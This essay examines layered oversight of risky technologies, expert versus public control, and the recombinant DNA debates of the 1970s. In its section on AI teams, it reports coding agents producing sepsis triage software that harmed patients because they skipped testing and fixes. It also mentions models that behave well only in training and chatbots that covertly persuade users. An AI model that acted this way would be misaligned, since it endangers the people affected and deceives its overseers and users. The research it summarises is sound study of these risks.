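| Learn from experience | Agencies began to audit toxicology laboratories after discovering flawed and fraudulent tests | Regulators usually wait for errors to appear |

The spray-can ban shows that governments don't always act too late. But it was relatively easy, because spray cans seemed less essential than other uses of fluorocarbons, which continued. By the mid-1980s, worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals were as high as at the peak of the controversy. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out of most of these chemicals, although Morone and Woodhouse had thought international action improbable.

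Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains success by whether people know enough about a risk and have enough power to control it. Governments do well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, scientists already understand many of the pollutants a new engine produces, even though the engine may work differently from an old one. Governments can also manage complex systems such as nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. They can control risky scientific research through public funding, since researchers form small communities and agencies can pause experiments while experts assess them.

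Parson wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, which, like the Fukushima accident, happened in an industry he considers well managed. Both industries' long-term records still support him. But layers of protection remain reliable only if someone independent keeps checking them.

Technologies that change quickly and have many uses lack most of these advantages. Their harms depend heavily on how people choose to use them, so knowing how they work is not enough to predict the damage. A single name, such as "artificial intelligence" or "synthetic biology", can cover so many activities that rules based on it easily include too much or too little. Cheap tools, such as the gene-editing kits that Parson says already sold for about $200, can also spread beyond the few organisations that regulators know how to inspect. Governments also have less control through public funding when private companies pay for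 the research.

Experience also goes out of date. Operators of nuclear plants and airliners learn most about a design when it stays much the same for years. If a new version of a technology appears every year, a rule that takes three years to write will be three versions behind when it is finished.

Parson proposes acting earlier, with less evidence. He wants risk assessments to cover how people might want to use a new capability, even when the answers are speculative. Governments could then impose broad controls and tighten or loosen them as they learn more. This resembles Collingridge's advice, but it requires the policy to be reversible as well as the technology. Parson would also give technical agencies more power, including some power to decide which technologies the rules cover. He accepts that this would move authority away from democratic bodies and make accountability harder. The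 737 MAX case shows why accountability matters, because the FAA had capable specialists of its own, but its managers sometimes overruled them when Boeing objected.

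## When do several layers of oversight reduce risk?

Boeing's engineers, the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, and the FAA itself all had a chance to block the 737 MAX's flight software. In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and two official bodies could each have insisted on better protection before the 2011 tsunami. People usually respond to such disasters by adding another check. How much the new check helps depends largely on whether it would catch what the others missed.

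*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the best-known picture of layered safety, comparing a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a procedure, and its holes are where a danger can get through. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

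In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in each layer of defence keep opening, closing and moving. Slips by front-line workers open some of them briefly. The longer-lasting holes are hidden faults, which Reason thought were easier to find and fix before an accident. At Chernobyl, however, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so the same people opened holes in several layers.

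### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each of three layers of oversight misses 10% of dangerous decisions. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A fourth such layer would cut that to 0.01%, enough to offset a tenfold rise in the harm a mistake causes.

Extra layers of oversight add nothing if they always miss the same bad decisions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

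Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. This is a common-cause failure. If each of n layers misses a share p of dangerous decisions, all of them together miss about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

When p and β are both 10%, three layers miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is roughly ten times what three independent layers would miss.

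| Layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if a tenth are shared | Missed if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Adding layers cannot bring the total miss rate below βp. If the possible damage grows tenfold once three such layers are in place, more layers of the same kind cannot bring the expected loss back down to its earlier level. Even a fairly poor check can reduce the loss much more if it is of a different kind. A fourth layer like the others would cut the misses only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while a check that missed half of all dangerous decisions, for reasons unrelated to why the other layers miss them, would cut the misses to 0.54%.

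The model is crude because it ignores flaws that defeat only two of three layers. It is also hard to estimate β for a regulator and a parliament, because there are far fewer failures to study than there are for pumps and valves.

Even engineers who want independent backups can fail to get them. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay by the design researcher Don Norman, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. Their lines ran close together in the tail, and in 1989 debris from a burst engine disabled all three.

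Combining protections with different weaknesses also tends to cost more. Dung and Mai assessed which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven AI safety methods. The three methods that were cheapest to add to current models shared five weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but not elsewhere. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses were also the most expensive. These are the researchers' tentative judgements, not test results, but they suggest that a company choosing the cheapest layers may get several that fail for the same reasons.

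### Why overseers fail together

Bodies that look separate on an organisation chart can share a weakness in several ways.

- They use the same data, as NASA and Thiokol did on the night before the Challenger launch.
- They depend on the same funders, and so have the same reason to avoid offending them.
- They consult the same advisers. A parliament that asks a regulator's experts whether the regulator was right will rarely learn anything new.
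- Their staff move between them. They bring useful knowledge, but also the assumptions of their last employer, and an inspector may hope for a job at the company.
- They rely on reports from the company they oversee. A second aviation agency that read only what Boeing sent the FAA would probably not have learned of the 2012 simulator test either.

A shared belief can have the same effect. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and foreign experts had reviewed its regulatory system in 2007. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's expert group INSAG, attributes their failure partly to a widespread assumption that Japanese plants could withstand rare, extreme natural events. Few people challenged this assumption because almost everyone shared it.

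INSAG recommends three independent groups that challenge one another: the industry, the regulator, and outsiders such as workers, neighbours and the press. It doubts that visiting experts can replace the outsiders, because the experts may seem part of the industry and may keep some findings private so that people will speak frankly to them.

AI can create a new common cause of failure. If the same model writes a program, defends it and tests it, all three stages may miss the same flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Using a different company's model for each check may therefore help less than it seems.

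The effect of who funds an overseer is easier to measure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of the violators.

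The researchers tried a different system at 233 of the 473 plants in their study. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development projects. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and Duflo and colleagues found that the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes largely together, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pay and how much from the rechecks.

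### When more guards make a site less secure

Adding a layer can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, who had studied near-misses with nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure because of shared failures, shirking and overconfidence.

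He used aircraft engines to explain shared failures. Suppose an airliner can fly on any one of its engines. On each flight, every engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 101 in 100,000. A second engine cuts it to 2.1 in 100,000, but with four engines it rises to 4 in 100,000 because there are more engines that could catch fire. A guard who secretly works for terrorists is like an engine fire, and each additional guard increases the chance of hiring such a person.

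Shirking means that guards become less alert because they expect others to act. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard makes every member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn replied that this result depends on how the loss is calculated. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, it never reaches zero. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

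| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the multiplying versions were more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, but there was no public data to settle the question. To test this, he suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with harmless weapons.

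More guards can also solve some of the problems they create. A larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, so that a traitor is never alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty would probably matter little. Guards are also more likely to fight, rather than run away, if they expect to outnumber the attackers and win.

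Overconfidence occurs when people take bigger risks because they believe they have a backup, much as Rasmussen found that people adapt to wider safety margins. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested all three ideas in a computer simulation. Overconfidence left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators but did not by itself make extra guards backfire. Shared failures did, because managers could properly supervise only a fixed number of guards, so infiltration grew as they hired more. When security fell, they hired still more guards. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some American plants had weakened background checks and cut training in their hurry to hire.

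The engine argument is less relevant to a committee that can only refuse permission, because such a committee cannot itself cause an accident. But it does apply to overseers who handle dangerous materials or secrets, since each one is another possible source of a leak. Shirking and overconfidence can affect any group of overseers.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

Shirking is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models behave similarly. In one task, models wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Even perfect software would have to spend $1,445 per patient to catch that many, so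 the models had to choose between safety and cost.

In some runs, one AI agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

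Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap across the five models. The same explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

Reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not work on the sepsis task either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing the work. With one model, even this combination closed only part of the gap on the news task.

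The study covers only Anthropic's models, and a team of AI agents differs from a group of government agencies. But the failure resembles the one at Zeebrugge, where no department could see the full danger. If three agencies each inspect one part of a project, they may all give their approval even though the project as a whole is dangerous. Making one agency responsible for the whole project should help if it also has the authority to demand changes. That agency can make mistakes too, so it still needs independent checks.

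### The cost of blocking good projects

Careful overseers sometimes stop harmless projects. If each of three independent layers blocks 10% of harmless projects, together they block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed projects are dangerous, and each layer of oversight misses 10% of the dangerous projects and blocks 10% of the good ones. Another layer is worth adding if the harm from one dangerous project, divided by the benefit lost by blocking a good one, exceeds the number in the last column.

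| Layer added | Extra dangerous projects stopped | Extra good projects blocked | Worth adding if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 99 | 11 |
| Second | 0.9 | 89 | 99 |
| Third | 0.09 | 80 | 891 |
| Fourth | 0.009 | 72 | 8,019 |

Each additional layer is justified only if the danger is nine times as great as the danger that justified the previous layer. If a dangerous project would do fifty times as much harm as a good one does good, one layer is enough. If it would do ten thousand times as much, four are worthwhile. But if a tenth of each layer's misses are shared with the other layers, the fourth is worthwhile only when the harm is more than about 10,900 times the good. These figures exclude the cost of running the layers and assume that blocked projects never return. If developers can correct a fault and apply again, blocking a good project does less harm.

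The number of objections needed to stop a project also matters. If two of the three bodies must object instead of one, the share of good projects wrongly blocked falls from 27% to 2.8%, but the share of dangerous projects let through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. Requiring two objections therefore suits ordinary products better than projects where a mistake can't be undone.

### Vetoes and published inspections

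Overseers can often reduce risk even when they cannot block anything. The auditors in Gujarat could not close a plant, yet plants cut their pollution once the auditors reported honestly. The audits went to a regulator with powers of its own, which probably helped.

An inspector who only publishes findings depends on others to act. If the inspector spots 90% of dangerous projects and others stop half of those in time, inspection prevents 45%, whereas a body that spots the same share and has a veto prevents 90%. The inspector also blocks fewer good projects than a veto would, especially if others check a warning before acting on it. Two independent vetoes in the earlier example would miss 1% of dangerous projects and block 19% of good ones. Adding this inspector would reduce the share of dangerous projects missed to 0.55%, and would block fewer additional good projects than a third veto.

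Inspectors can also make the other layers of oversight more independent by giving them measurements that did not come from the company. But if every layer relies on the same inspector, that inspector's errors can make them all fail together.

Publicizing a mistake works best when people still have time to correct it. A veto is more useful when the harm would be immediate or permanent, because a report published afterwards cannot prevent it. Even an early warning may achieve nothing if nobody has to respond, as with Tina Merlin's reporting on the Vajont dam.

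## Why put the public in control and not experts alone?

Experts could run most of the checks described so far without help from the public. Inspectors can measure pollution, regulators can refuse licences and judges can stop an experiment, whether or not they were elected. Supporters of democratic control therefore have to show what the public would add.

### The case for guardianship

The American political scientist Robert Dahl opposed guardianship but took it seriously. In *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he traced the idea to Plato and Confucius. Guardians would need to know what is good for the public and how to achieve it, and be virtuous enough to pursue it instead of their own interests. Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the best argument for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and no other policy could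 kill as many people. He also thought it unfair to reject guardianship merely because brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, since democratic ideals would also look bad if judged by their worst uses.

Voters' record on prevention helps the case for control by experts alone. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though preparedness prevented damage worth far more than it cost. Officials who never faced an election could spend the money where it did the most good.

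Guardianship also does not require a dictator. *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* (Shaveko, 2024), a Russian-language critique of Dahl, points out that the public does not vote on who gets a medical licence, and that physicists decide who counts as a physicist. A country could choose its officials by open competition, as China and Singapore partly do, and let each profession decide matters in its own field. Most adults are professionals at something, so power would be spread widely even without elections.

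### Dahl's reply

Dahl argued that decisions about dangerous technology are partly moral, and that technical experts have no special competence in morals. A physicist can estimate how many people a nuclear strike would kill, but physics cannot settle whether a country may threaten such a strike to deter an attack, or whether it should retaliate after its own cities are destroyed. Dahl suspected that working on nuclear weapons might even weaken a person's moral sense.

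Ordinary hazards also raise the question of whose safety should come first. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) describes how American regulators made meat companies put guard rails around cutting machines to protect workers, but the rails turned out to be unsanitary and exposed consumers to infected meat. An engineer can estimate both dangers, but has no special authority to decide which group to put first.

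Dahl also doubted the experts' technical judgement. The United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviets did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. In 1982 the centre responsible for warning North America of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply.

These examples show that experts make mistakes, but not that the public would make fewer. Dahl took another example from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People are told that a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and are asked to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people choose the first. When the same programmes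 are described by how many people would die, so that 400 die under the first, most choose the second. Experts are as inconsistent as everyone else, which weakens their claim to rule but does not strengthen the public's.

Dahl's argument about power is better. A patient who consults a doctor can ignore the advice or find another doctor, but people who hand all authority to guardians can get it back only by revolution. Rulers whom nobody can remove tend to serve themselves, and their subordinates tend to tell them what they want to hear. Dahl added that no authoritarian state had found a reliable way to select good guardians or dismiss bad ones.

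Shaveko objects to each step. People who study ethics for a living may well reason about it better than most voters. Rulers need somebody to check them, but that need not be the public, since expert bodies could check one another. Voters can be selfish too. He repeats an example from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino, in which everyone else in a block of flats votes to make the ground-floor resident pay for repairing the lift.

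Shaveko is right that Dahl's conclusion does not follow from corruption alone. But expert bodies that answer only to one another would share an interest in keeping their power, which could make them all fail at once. The people a bad decision would harm do not share that interest. The villagers at Vajont knew less geology than the power company's consultants but had more reason to worry about the mountain. The example of the lift is harder to answer, because a town could just as easily vote to put a waste dump next to its smallest neighbourhood.

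### Consent to risk

One way to protect that neighbourhood is to require people's agreement before exposing them to danger. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows why fairness matters as well as the total number of deaths. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause ten, so a manager who wanted only to minimise deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him. Hansson starts from people's right not to be put at risk by others, and then asks when something else can override it.

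Shrader-Frechette takes a stricter view, arguing that imposing a hazard is justified only if the people affected understand it, have freely agreed to it and are compensated. She models this on medicine, where a doctor may not decide for a patient even if the patient misjudges the danger.

She admits that real consent is hard to get. People with good information and other choices usually refuse dangerous work, while those who accept it often have little choice. When she was writing, absentee companies controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights, and with them the only jobs, in Appalachia, a poor mining region of the eastern United States. A miner there could take a dangerous job, leave home or go without work, and higher pay did not make that a free choice.

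A rule that requires everyone's consent gives everyone a veto. Suppose a project affects 10,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Hansson points out that any resident could ban cars from a town, and any driver could stop the neighbours from heating their houses with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates".

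Hansson therefore looks for a rule that would allow ordinary life without sacrificing some people to others. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gains from being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. One person may live near a factory whose products only strangers use, while using goods from a factory that pollutes the strangers' air. Hansson's final rule allows a risk if it belongs to a fair social system that benefits the person exposed. He adds the fairness requirement because benefit alone would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

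This answers the objection about vetoes, but it gives up individual consent. Somebody has to decide whether the system is fair, and if guardians decide, the people who bear the risk cannot challenge their decision. So the argument from consent supports giving those people a say, but not individual vetoes. A national majority vote may not be enough, because the many who benefit can outvote the few who live next to the plant. Some people at risk also have no vote. Van Buuren points out that no single state can control nuclear weapons democratically, because the people its weapons might kill abroad cannot take part.

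Shrader-Frechette wants companies to negotiate with the communities that would bear a risk, and governments to pay for the communities' own lawyers and scientists. Critics say this lets companies bribe poor towns. She replies that society, not the negotiation, is to blame if people are desperate enough to accept. Her reply is incomplete, because the danger still ends up with the poor. Hansson's rule would forbid such a deal if the system behind it was unfair, even if the town agreed.

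### Finding mistakes through free criticism

Public control can also be defended, without appealing to rights, as a way to limit the damage rulers do. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that we should replace Plato's question of who should rule with the question of how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. His answer was to make sure that people could criticise them freely and remove them without bloodshed. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when one has gone badly wrong.

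In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody can foresee all the effects of a policy, so governments do better to move in small steps and let different groups point out harms that others have missed. His argument gives a reason to expect many critics to find more mistakes than a few officials would. Beekeepers, for example, had good reason to notice what spraying orchards did to bees.

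The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed close to 30 million people by his estimate. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, and no newspaper or opposition party could criticize them. Local officials also exaggerated their harvests, so at the worst point the leaders thought they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. India had a terrible famine under British rule in 1943 but none on that scale after independence, despite serious crop failures. During a drought in 1973, the state of Maharashtra quickly created temporary jobs for about five million people.

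The contrast between India and China is striking, and Sen can explain how free criticism made the difference, even though critics point to deadly food crises under elected governments, such as those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005.

Sen's evidence on famine applies only partly to technology. Everyone can see a famine within weeks, the remedy is well known, and voters reward relief. Sen stressed that India did much worse against everyday undernourishment, which kills people steadily without making news. Slow harms from technology, such as those of DDT or asbestos, are more like undernourishment than famine. Criticism can help against a sudden, irreversible disaster only if it comes beforehand.

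The Chernobyl accident fits Sen's account. Tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods in that type of reactor could briefly raise its power. According to a 1992 report by the nuclear expert group INSAG, the designers told other plants about this, but the recommended changes to operating instructions were never made. Soviet journalists and voters could not ask why. But the Vajont and Fukushima disasters happened in democracies with a free press, so elections and a free press do not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning.

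### Majorities and shared errors

Popper's argument doesn't depend on voters being especially wise, but some people think a majority can be wiser than its members. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, one answer is right, and each member decides independently with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

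The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a dam will hold, and how much danger is acceptable may not be one. It also applies to experts. A panel of eleven who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right answer about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 voters.

The benefit of numbers depends on voters making different mistakes. If 30 of the 101 voters always follow the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 61%, barely better than the newspaper alone. When the newspaper is wrong, 51 of the other 71 voters must be right for the majority to be right, and usually only about 43 are. A panel of experts with the same training can lose its advantage in the same way.

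### Persuasion by AI

Millions of voters now talk to a few AI models, which could influence them more than any newspaper. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8, even though they had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

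Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can give, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and only about 12 under these limits. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

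The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The researchers had also paid everyone to take part in the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots secretly argued against their users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted support by 21 points immediately afterwards.

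The secret campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. Users who offered it more openings were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument. They also rated it as more biased than the normal version and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so a secret campaign might achieve even less in a heated election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

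The jury theorem can be used to estimate roughly how these results could affect a vote. If a chatbot argued for the wrong answer and cut each voter's accuracy from 60% to 59%, a majority of 101 voters would still be right about 97% of the time. If it cut their accuracy to 39%, the majority would be right about 1% of the time, but a drop that large would require nearly everyone to have a long conversation with the chatbot about the same question shortly before voting. A one-point drop can still matter when opinion is evenly divided. Among a million independent voters, lowering each voter's accuracy from 50.5% to 49.5% would change the majority from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong.

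So quiet nudging does not yet put voters' judgements in much danger, but long discussions about their votes would if people started having them with the same few models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind those models could decide which positions the models argue for. If the models are accurate, these discussions could also make voters better informed. Outside auditors could help by checking whether a model's political answers suddenly change.

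### Are voters competent enough?

Some philosophers and economists think voters were a poor check on government long before AI. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury, because ignorant voters impose risks on everyone else. He suggests trying systems that give more power to people who know more, such as one that gives extra votes to people who pass a test. This objection is awkward for anyone who defends public control by appealing to consent, because it starts from the same concern about people who endanger others.

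But a knowledge test would probably favour people with more education and money. Hazardous plants and waste dumps are often in poorer places, so the test would take influence away from many of the people most exposed to their risks. Governments would also be tempted to write the test to suit themselves.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a different objection in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Using a survey of 1,510 Americans and 250 economists, he argued that the public's mistakes about the economy lean in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. He added that voters have little reason to correct these mistakes, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Someone who wrongly believes a car is safe may die in it, but a voter's mistaken belief about nuclear power has almost no effect on that voter.

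People make similar mistakes about risk. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Respondents tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from common ones, such as strokes. Such errors can be deadly if they lead a country to choose coal over nuclear power.

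Yet the public can disagree with experts without being wrong about the facts. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. He and his colleagues had earlier found that ordinary people expected nuclear power to kill very few people in a normal year. They ranked it so high because they feared a catastrophe, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths.

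Shrader-Frechette goes too far when she concludes from such differences that there is no real distinction between actual and perceived risk. An estimate of how many people coal smoke kills can be right or wrong, whatever anyone feels about it. But she is right that people may reasonably care whether a danger is catastrophic or imposed on them without their agreement, and a count of deaths leaves that out.

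### Letting experts estimate and the public decide

If experts are better at estimating danger but have no special right to decide how much of it others should bear, an obvious solution is to divide the work between experts and the public. There are several ways to do this.

| Design | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the acceptable level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Agency experts | The same experts, whom elected politicians can replace | Moral choices can pass as technical ones |
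| Limit set by law | Agency experts | Elected legislature | One rule may suit some places badly |
| Local negotiation | Experts chosen by each side | The company and the people at risk | Poor communities may trade safety for money |
| Expert veto | Expert council | Elected legislature, but the council can block its decisions | The council gains power over moral questions |

Brennan considers giving experts a veto. This could stop a reckless majority, and it would give experts less power than full guardianship because they could only reject proposals. But they could also reject safety rules, so a veto would not always favour caution.

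A limit set by law is probably the best starting point for hazards that affect the whole country, because it lets voters see the moral choice being made. Before the 1980s reforms of American risk assessment, safety rules for cars implied spending $30,000 to save a life, while those for the steel industry implied $5 million. No legislature had openly chosen this difference, though there might have been a good reason for it. Local negotiation is more useful when most of the danger falls on one community.

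Even a limit based on average risk can involve an unstated moral choice. Regulators often treat a yearly risk of death below one in a million as negligible, but Shrader-Frechette points out that the same exposure can be much more dangerous for children, the elderly or people who have already absorbed other poisons. A legislature would have to say whether its limit protects the average person or the most vulnerable one.

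A more basic problem with the division of labour is that experts cannot always measure risks as small as the ones the public cares about. Hansson explains that studies of human populations can usually detect an increase in disease only if it is at least about 10%. The lifetime risk of dying of a common illness such as heart disease is roughly 10%, so a chemical could kill one in 100 people exposed to it without a study detecting it. Proposed limits on such risks are usually between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Experts must therefore rely on models and safety margins, and how cautious those should be is partly a moral question too. In the 1980s, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that ten years' exposure to wood products containing formaldehyde could cause cancer in two people out of 10,000. Some experts called the estimate premature, and others thought it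 too low.

The public therefore has to decide how to treat uncertainty as well as how much risk to accept. Shrader-Frechette would have the government pay for competing risk assessments, so that people could see which assumptions made the results differ. A law could then require the cautious end of the range of risk estimates to fall below the accepted limit.

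## What happened when the public took part in decisions about dangerous technology?

Few governments have let experts estimate a danger and then asked the public what to do about it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, came close in 1976, when it asked a small group of residents whether scientists at Harvard and MIT should splice genes. By then, scientists had been arguing about the danger among themselves for five years.

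### How scientists paused their own research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA joined from different sources is called recombinant DNA. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to remind Berg that the virus made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

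New enzymes soon made it much easier to join DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Scientists observed the pause, although nobody could have punished them for ignoring it.

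About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg chose the guests himself, and the journalists who attended had to promise to publish nothing until the end. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The meeting never formally discussed the letter. Several lawyers also told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against a statement that let most of the work resume under safeguards.

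The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Its full guidelines, issued in June 1976, banned six types of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

### The Cambridge review board

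Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) recounts that the university announced a public meeting about the plan in a newspaper's classified advertisements, and that the notice mentioned renovation but not recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's biologists objected, and in June 1976 a Boston weekly put the quarrel on its cover.

Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called public hearings. He asked Harvard's delegation to speak plain English, telling them to "refrain from using the alphabet", a remark that is recorded in *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's film of the hearings. He talked about Frankenstein, but he also asked sensible questions, such as why anyone would put the laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

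The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan wrote that he had rejected a board with a mix of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not taken a side.

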